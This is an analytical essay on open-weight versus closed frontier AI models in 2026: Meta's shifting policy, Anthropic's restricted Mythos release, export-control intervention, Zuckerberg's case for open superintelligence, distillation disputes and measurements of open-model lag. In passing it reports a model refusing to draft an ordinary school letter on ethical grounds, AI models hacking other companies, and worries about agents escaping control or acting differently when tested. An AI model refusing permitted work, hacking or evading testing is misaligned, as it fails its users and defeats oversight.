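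Bostrom also gave several arguments for openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of OpenAI's original aims. It also lets outsiders examine a system. He thought this might help safety more than performance, because developers get frequent evidence of what their system can do but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. And competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush.

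He was less convinced that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness and that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and choose its values. Zuckerberg has since made a balance of power his main argument for wide access.

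The argument also depends on the lab in front using its lead for safety. There is some evidence that labs will do this, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently delayed work on new models for safety reasons. But keeping weights secret hasn't given any lab a large lead. It holds back the followers, but the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and still put pressure on one another.

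Bostrom argued that a lab could be open early and close later, because information published long before superintelligence would probably have spread by then anyway. He recognised that a promise to share is worth little if the lab can withdraw it when sharing begins to matter. In 2017 he described openness as built into OpenAI's brand, but OpenAI no longer publishes the weights of its best models. He also favoured partial openness, in which labs share their safety techniques, goals and plans, but not necessarily the technical details of their systems.

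### Meta's changes of policy

Meta's policy has shifted both towards and away from open models since 2024, so readers can compare the company's explanations with its actions. The last column of the table lists commercial motives that journalists reported or inferred.

| When | What Meta did | Reason Meta gave | Likely commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Defended open source and released Llama weights | Wide access, less concentrated power | Influence among developers |
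| July 2025 | Warned that it would open models selectively | New safety concerns | Llama 4 had disappointed |
| April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model | Biological risk | Selling access |
| August 2026 | Opened a small model, Muse Glimmer | Less concentrated power, competition with China | Regaining momentum, reassuring investors |
| October 2026 | Opened a version of Muse Spark, kept Muse Wonder closed | The open model had met its release criteria | Selling the stronger model |

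In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025). In Meta's July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, he still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible. But he expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns, which he did not specify, so the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The commercial explanation appeared first in the press. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited people familiar with Meta's plans, who said in December that a new model codenamed Avocado, due the following spring, might be closed so that Meta could control it and sell access. The Decoder's summary, *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, added that the open approach had lost support inside the company after Llama 4 performed poorly,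 and that Meta was using several outside companies' models to train Avocado.

Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would also include open models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the remaining risks were acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant, which is a narrower conclusion than that the weights would be safe for anyone to use.

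In June, Alexandr Wang said that Meta's Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially in biology, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health to get an edge* reports that Meta reduced the risks before launch, and that the findings led it to keep the weights private. Wang also conceded that Muse Spark wasn't as good as the leading models, so a lab may face these safety risks before it reaches the frontier.

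Later tests support him. In July, Meta (2026) reported that it couldn't rule out Muse Spark 1.1 meeting the company's "high risk" threshold without safeguards, in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards brought the risk down to "moderate or lower".

In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Zuckerberg told Axios, in *Zuckerberg*, that he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others raise. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company. Nolan saw the new policy partly as an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and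 thought it would give Meta a political argument for support from users and the government.

Meta released the weights of the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on October 15. It gave the model extra safety training because others would be able to modify it, and said the model had passed its release criteria. Meta's independent directors can now approve such criteria and review whether each release meets them. But users who have the weights can cheaply undo safety training, so the extra training is a weak answer to the concern Wang raised in June, unless Meta found a way to prevent this or concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared.

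By October Meta also had a better model to sell, Muse Wonder, which costs customers as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Meta offers the strongest version, Muse Wonder Full, only to subscribers of its coding service. Safety may well have affected when and how Meta opened Muse Spark. But Meta opened an older model and kept the new one closed, which a business would also do if it wanted both influence among developers and revenue from its best product.

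### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations, and the programme included $100 million in usage credits, according to mythos.one.

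Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, the first time it had published such a description without offering the model commercially (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying it did not plan to make the model "generally available" but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of that class safely and at scale.

Anthropic took a step towards that goal on June 9, when it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions in some fields. Anthropic describes their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. A lab can offer one model with different safeguards for different users only if it runs the model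 itself, because anyone could build the less restricted version from published weights.

Project Glasswing and Zuckerberg's case for open models are both based on the idea that powerful AI can help defenders, but they differ on who should get it and when. Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations a head start over attackers, while small software companies outside the programme had to wait for access or rely on others to fix the code they used. An open release would have given the model to those companies and to attackers on the same day. The head start seems more useful than an open release for flaws that a model can find faster than people can repair them, though it lasts only until another lab offers a similar model to everyone.

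### The government's intervention in June 2026

The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5 became public. Anthropic restored both on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives these dates and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. President Trump's executive order that month had only asked companies to submit frontier models for inspection voluntarily, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

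The order worked because Anthropic still held the weights. If the company had published them on June 9, officials could still have stopped it from offering the service, but thousands of people might already have had copies. A government that wants to be able to withdraw a model therefore has a reason to discourage open releases of the most capable ones. A lab that expects such orders also has a reason to keep its models closed, because it might be unable to comply once the weights were public.

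The episode gives customers a reason to prefer open weights, since no one else can switch off a model that runs on their own hardware. To reduce the conflict, Zuckerberg suggests that labs give the government copies of each model during training, along with engineers to help repair critical systems, so that officials wouldn't need to delay its release. He warns that even a month's delay could let foreign models race ahead. Officials would still have to decide what to do if they found a danger that no one could fix in time.

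Government pressure hasn't amounted to a ban on open weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open four months after the order against Anthropic, though it wasn't Meta's strongest model.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the lab

Labs that aim for superintelligence have a reason to keep their best models even from customers. If exclusive use of a model doubles the speed of a lab's research, the lab makes as much progress in two months as its rivals make in four. It can also run experiments on the chips it would otherwise need to serve customers, and competitors can't distil the model without access to its outputs.

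Zuckerberg describes the extreme case, in which AI can improve itself and any lab that doesn't devote substantial compute to this falls behind. A self-improving system might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt as other systems do. A lab with such a system and 1% of the world's compute would then have slightly more intelligence than everyone else combined (100 units against 99). He says "the most dangerous scenario" is one where labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could check the result.

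He proposes that Meta and other companies build so much computing capacity that they can use most of it to serve people's own goals and still have enough for AI self-improvement to stay competitive. Each lab would have to limit its work on self-improvement, which by his own account would decide who wins. That would require outside enforcement or a great deal of trust between competitors, even if labs published their models from the previous year.

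Most labs, however, are under financial pressure to sell access to their models. They need customers to help pay for the next data centre, and investors want to see products. A lab with patient investors, such as Safe Superintelligence, can wait longer before releasing a product, but it has had far less compute than the companies that sell access to their models.

The leading labs already have unreleased models, though they don't always hold them back to get ahead. OpenAI, for example, shelved one in September because its researchers had concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab has shelved a model or its staff use it every day to build the next one, so Amodei's proposed rules would cover internal use as well as public release.

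## The case for open superintelligence and the developers pursuing it

Zuckerberg considers a lab that keeps its strongest models to itself more dangerous than one that releases them. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026, he argues that superintelligence will be safest if as many people as possible can direct it.

### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and couldn't be benevolent to everyone. He therefore rejects the idea that researchers could make the world safe by perfecting one such system. He wants each agent to share its user's goals rather than its developer's, within legal and safety limits. As an example of what he wants to avoid, he describes a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective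 parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

He then argues that people will keep one another in check if they all have superintelligence. Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better lawyers. He reasons the same way about hacking and business. A lab that keeps a powerful model for itself removes this check, whatever safety reasons it gives.

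Zuckerberg wants labs to spend most of their compute on serving people and some on AI self-improvement to stay competitive. He accepts that a self-improving AI would be pursuing its own goals, but he doesn't think this is harmful in itself, as long as people direct the large majority of the world's intelligence.

People do disagree about values, but a developer can enforce a few widely shared limits without settling every dispute. Nearly everyone would want an AI to refuse to help start a pandemic, even though no AI could please everyone on standardised testing. An AI that escaped human control might also serve nobody's values, however many people had copies of it. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, objects mainly that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power instead of whether people can control the systems. Anthony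 Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, made a similar point when speaking to Chan and Ortutay. AI models, including one of Meta's, had already hacked other companies at least three times, so he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

Zuckerberg answers that people won't trust an agent that acts against their interests. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning them. Everyday use would expose an agent that kept booking the wrong flights, but it would reveal much less about what the agent would do with a rare opportunity to gain power, especially if the agent could tell when people were testing it.

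Platformer adds that the essay's policy proposals, such as faster data centre construction and legal protection for distillation, closely match Meta's commercial interests. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Some of Meta's own staff are more cautious, however. Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, signed the July statement in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to create a way to slow AI development.

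### The share of compute for self-improvement

Suppose labs gave a share *s* of all compute to Zuckerberg's hypothetical self-improving system, which is 100 times as efficient as others, and personal agents used the rest. People would then direct

(1 − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) + 100*s*)

of the total intelligence. If self-improvement took 10% of the compute, people would direct 90% of the chips but only about 8% of the intelligence. To leave people with even a bare majority, labs would have to keep self-improvement below 1% of compute.

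The problem would disappear if labs passed every efficiency gain on to personal agents as soon as the system found it, because the agents would then get as much from each chip as the system does. But a lab in a close race would have a strong reason to use a new method privately first, and safety testing before each release would add to the delay. Zuckerberg's plan therefore depends at least as much on how quickly labs share improvements as on how much computing power they build.

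### Attack and defence

The example of the lawyers works partly because a court has a judge, rules and a way to enforce its decisions. Hackers and their victims have no judge, so the outcome depends on who uses the model first and how quickly they can act on what it finds. If a model finds the same flaws for everyone, a software company can run it before launching a product and leave attackers little to discover. A hospital with old equipment that nobody maintains can't fix the flaws, but attackers can still use the model to find a way in.

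The same model can therefore favour defenders in one place and attackers in another. Zuckerberg's plan to change strategy if harmful examples appear is reasonable for harms that start small. Platformer objects that he never explains how it would work for a harm that people can't learn from in time, such as an engineered pandemic.

Zuckerberg expects the authorities to have more compute and, in some cases, better models, so he doesn't rely on equality for defence. That may be sensible, but it means safety would come partly from the state's advantage. The essay also warns about government tyranny, and his main protection against it is to give individuals private agents.

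### Equal weights and unequal compute

Two people with the same model weights aren't equally powerful if one has far more chips. Running one copy of Inkling takes about eight chips, while a cluster like Meta's, with 83,000 GPUs, could run several thousand copies.

How much it helps to run more copies of a model depends on the task. Extra copies do little to improve the answer to a single question, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A person with one copy could therefore get legal or medical advice nearly as good as what a large company gets, provided they could afford to let the model reason for as long.

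A search for flaws in thousands of programs is different because it can be split into separate jobs, as can much of AI research. Someone with several thousand copies of a model could do several thousand times as much of this work as someone with one copy, at least until coordination problems or a shortage of experiments limited the gain. Publishing weights would therefore spread good advice much more evenly than the ability to build the next model.

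### Access through a paid service

Most people would use Meta's superintelligence through a service, without downloading its weights. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more compute. He says the auction would guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bids also depend on how much money people have, so a drug company could outbid a patient investigating their own illness. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a sceptical reply, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

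A model can be closed even if anyone can use the service built on it. Meta could change the model, raise the price or close an account. Zuckerberg's promised private mode would stop Meta from reading people's conversations, but not from withdrawing the service. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, supports Zuckerberg's goal but compares the plan to "home ownership in a company town" (Shimabukuro, 2026). Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* likewise argues that an agent supplied by a huge platform doesn't give its user control over AI.

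Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI. But he added that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed, even fully open ones. Downloaded weights solve part of this problem because nobody can take them away. But users would still depend on Meta for the next version, and Bostrom's worry about shared flaws would apply to billions of agents built on one model. A balance of power would be more convincing if several independent developers released strong open models.

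### Who builds very large open-weight models

Several such developers already exist, though none has published a superintelligent model. The table lists one notable release from each of six developers, largest first. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use, modify and sell a model with few conditions.

| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | Its own, with conditions for large businesses |
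| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling (2026) | 975 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 671 billion | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Coder (2025) | 480 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | K2-Horizon (2026) | 375 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (2026) | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts K3's active parameters at 104 billion and describes it as the largest open-weight release at the time. Moonshot said on its Kimi blog that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. It acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A trailing company gives up less by publishing its best model than the leader would.

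Moonshot says it wants to support the open-weight ecosystem and make models easier to deploy and build on, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026). It also published some of its training software, including a library that moves data between a model's experts and a system for running agents in isolated environments. Better methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising the low-level code that runs on its chips, so AI is already helping to build open models as well as closed ones.

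K3's licence requires businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if they sell access to models, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use. Moonshot can therefore earn money from large hosting companies while most users pay it nothing, though it would have to enforce the terms in other countries' courts.

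Alibaba has connected open models to superintelligence most explicitly. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap in which AI would first learn from people, then help them by acting in the world, and finally surpass them by improving itself. Wu wanted Alibaba's Qwen models to become the equivalent of Android, the free operating system on most of the world's phones. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit when customers run a free model on its machines. But Alibaba launched a closed model at the same event, Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. In July 2026 the company previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen 3.8.

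DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that kept learning, and that publishing its work helped attract good people.

In the United States, Meta's larger open release is Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token. Meta's Alexandr Wang called it the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Hugging Face (2026) recommends the much smaller Muse Glimmer for privacy-sensitive work such as document analysis. Thinking Machines gives Inkling away but sells a customisation service. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in a round led by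 Nvidia in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. It planned to keep most of its data and training systems private and sell to large companies and governments that want to run AI themselves.

Nvidia also makes open models. It announced Ultra, the largest model in its Nemotron 3 series, with about 500 billion parameters. Open models suit Nvidia because the organisations that run them need chips, and because a market with many developers makes it less dependent on a few very large customers.

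Very few large projects publish everything. Besides Marin, the main example is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of six models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The release includes 380 saved copies from different points in training, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 collections of code. Researchers can regenerate the data for the later stages with the published software. Four of the models learned from the same 22 trillion tokens, so outsiders can study the effect of size with much less interference from other changes. The university trained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens before the later stages, which by the usual rule took

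6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (15.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is close to the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Marin's largest model. Both runs used about a tenth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### Paying for open models

Most large open models depend on companies that make their money elsewhere. Meta has advertising, Alibaba has its cloud business and Nvidia has chips. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Google could also use advertising revenue to subsidise its models. These subsidies can be very large, but they last only while openness suits the company, as Meta's changes of policy showed.

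Donations leave researchers freer to publish everything. Marin began at Stanford and trained its earlier models on computers donated by Google. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, donated the computing for its largest model, according to Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's full-time engineers. The plan is to run 768 chips for 80 days, or about 1.5 million chip-hours, which would be worth about $6 million at an illustrative $4 per chip-hour. At the same price, 90 days on a cluster of 83,000 chips would cost over $700 million, which few foundations could afford.

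Governments could pay more. The Abu Dhabi government founded the university that made K2-Horizon. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build fully open models for science. That money has to cover several years of work and would pay for only about a fifth of that 90-day run. A government that spent billions might want a say in what the developers published.

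Nathan Lambert, the researcher who doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway progress, has proposed a consortium that would share the cost of strong open models among the organisations that need them. If a programme cost $2 billion a year, 40 members could each pay $50 million, far less than any of them would spend building a comparable model alone. But a company could refuse to join and download the model anyway, so members would need some other benefit, such as earlier access or influence over what the model learns to do. Even so, a consortium would be better able to withstand one company's change of strategy than a project with a single sponsor.

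Open developers can reduce their costs by following the leaders. At Genewein and colleagues' rates, spending grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar goes 4.5 times as far as it did the year before. A developer matching the leader's run from a year ago would therefore need about an eleventh of what the leader spends today, and one matching the run from two years ago would need less than a hundredth. If the leader spends $1 billion, that is roughly $89 million and $8 million.

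Even with this saving, if the leaders' spending continues to rise 2.5-fold a year, the cost of staying one year behind them will rise at the same rate, from $89 million to about $3.5 billion in four years. These figures leave out experiments and staff, and assume that followers learn the better methods. Donors could probably keep supporting models for research, but an open developer that wants to stay close to the frontier will need the backing of a wealthy company, a government or a group of paying members.

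### Training spread over many sites

Developers could also combine computers that different organisations already own. The main obstacle is how much data the sites would have to exchange after every training step. For Marin's 535 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of adjustments to the weights is about 1.07 terabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 14 minutes, whereas Marin planned to complete each step in about 18 seconds.

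In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that greatly reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes, and each continues from the result. In a test with eight groups of chips, the method did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If each site could match Marin's planned speed, 500 steps would take nearly two and a half hours, so a 14-minute exchange would add about 10% to the training time.

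In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the pretraining compute for Marin's largest model. Reinforcement learning should be easier to distribute, because many computers can attempt tasks separately and send back only their attempts and scores.

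Larger models make decentralised training harder. In the simplest version, each site needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model, which rules out home computers for anything the size of Kimi K3. The organisers also have to cope with sites that drop out or deliberately send bad updates. Even if all of this worked, someone would still have to pay for the chips and electricity. Decentralised training helps mainly when several universities or companies have spare capacity but none has enough for a large run, so it could suit a consortium.

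### The dispute over distillation

Followers can also save money by training their models on the output of better ones, a practice called distillation, which closed labs want to limit. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Chan and Ortutay, the Trump administration has vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. US officials accept some distillation as legitimate but consider large-scale extraction theft of intellectual property.

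If each of those exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Marin used in pretraining. Distillation on that scale couldn't replace pretraining, but it could help a great deal afterwards, when a much smaller number of good examples can teach a model how to work through a problem or use a tool.

Anthropic and US officials have also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's output, according to The Indian Express. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, because the Commerce Department's order took it offline for most of June. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in post-training, but they can't explain K3's size, its architecture or most of its pretraining. Older Claude models could have contributed more.

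Zuckerberg defends distillation on principle, arguing that all AI models derive from human knowledge and that learning from other models is how the open-source ecosystem works. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta trained Muse Spark using outside models, including Alibaba's Qwen and open models from OpenAI and Google. Learning from a model that its developer published for others to use is different from opening false accounts to get round a closed service's rules, but Zuckerberg's principle would seem to allow a company to learn from the answers of either kind of model.

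The closed labs reasonably complain that copying lets competitors benefit from research they didn't pay for. Distillation may also pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. But the labs' complaint is weaker because they trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Customers also benefit when a cheaper competitor appears.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. A lab can close suspicious accounts and hide its model's full reasoning, but a customer collecting training data may look much like one doing a lot of ordinary work. A US ban would also be easier to enforce against American open developers than against Chinese ones, and Zuckerberg warns that the United States would lose its lead under such restrictions. Closed labs can protect themselves more reliably by keeping their best models for internal use. Open developers would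 then have to work out for themselves how to reach the same abilities, which would cost more.

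## How far open models trail and what the gap would mean

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed models on the market. For nearly all of these estimates, researchers worked out how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. This method doesn't show how long open models will take to reach today's best closed score, which depends on how fast each side improves from now on.

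### How researchers measure the lag

Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). For each day, the paper compares the best open model with the closed models released by then, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Because benchmark results are noisy, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index on many random resamples of the data and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. That test is generous, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

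In the same data, open models trail by eight index points on average. Epoch AI has measured progress across the field at about 14 points a year, so closed models would need nearly seven months to gain eight points. The lag in this one data set can therefore reasonably be given as four, six or seven months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method treats models like students taking an exam, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. A model's chance of completing a task is then

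1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model completed half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures the lag in hacking ability by comparing models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a similar estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

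Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that American open models had been much further behind than Chinese ones until December 1, when Amazon released Ergo, an open model with about a trillion parameters.

| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
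| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6–7 months |
| Lambert | December 2026 | Chinese open models | 4–6 months |
| Lambert | December 2026 | American open models before Ergo | 8–9 months |
| Lambert | December 2026 | Ergo | 6 months |

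### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old, rather than eight. CAISI's results show that the difference comes from private tests, on which V4 Pro trails further. GPT-5.5 beat it by 81% to 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but by 78% to 44% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

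Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Lambert thinks the best open developers do this a little and the worst do it a lot. But he points out that outsiders can't find the mistakes in a private test, so they have to trust whoever built it.

Estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 varied even more. When the model came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the assumed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's index, which accounts for how hard each benchmark is, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind,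 based on a preliminary score.

Government tests found a larger gap in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, but the best models did for about 20 of the flaws.

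A model's rank can also change when the index changes. In October, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked about fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Within days, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version that gave more weight to difficult scientific work, and eight closed models then ranked above K3.1 Pro.

### Unreleased models

These estimates cover only models that labs have announced or released, so they leave out any that labs are using privately. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and 105 days before the public could use Fable 5. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

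Open developers also take time to publish, so the lag grows only by the difference between the closed lab's delay and theirs. For example, an open model might be released six months after a closed one. If the closed lab used its model internally for three and a half months before release, and the open developer published its model one month after finishing it, the open developer finished eight and a half months after the closed lab.

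Mythos also shows that measuring the lag by the age of the closed models an open model matches can mislead. K3 matched closed models about five months old, but scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take roughly nine to eleven months from Mythos Preview's announcement to equal its general score. They caught up faster in hacking. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by the end of September, less than six months after Anthropic's announcement, and Lambert judged in October that the model had reached Mythos's level.

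### Size and training compute

The largest open models now seem comparable in size to some closed ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A remark by the chief executive of the coding company Cursor led scaling01 to infer that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have about 1.5 trillion each. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 may be closer to three trillion, and rumours put Mythos at ten trillion. No lab has confirmed these figures.

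Differences in training compute are much larger. The figures below come from Epoch AI (2026), which labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 (from Elon Musk's xAI) as speculative.

| Model | Release | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
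| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, with about an eleventh of the compute. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, the highest mainstream estimate, that improvement would explain a factor of about three over that time. Distillation, errors in the estimates and training aimed at benchmarks could account for the rest. Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

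These figures are good evidence that a developer can follow the frontier without one of the largest training runs. They are weaker evidence that it could lead without one, since Moonshot knew from earlier models what was possible. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged K3 to be about six months behind overall, closer in post-training and further behind in pretraining, where compute matters most.

### Lambert's two exponentials

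Lambert (2026) argues in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* that open and closed models are improving in different ways because customers want different things from them. The closed labs sell the highest intelligence available. Coding agents are the first large market where customers keep paying a premium for it, because a slightly better agent lets them get visibly more done. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for today's tools. Revenue from coding agents helps pay for the talent, data and compute that go into the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic also design the model to work with its tools and the systems that run it, whereas an open developer has to make a model that works on many different systems.

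Open models do better where a certain level of intelligence is enough and customers care about price or control. AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved reliably. But Lambert noted in November that a chip shortage let services running open models charge well above cost, which made the price advantage smaller than it could be.

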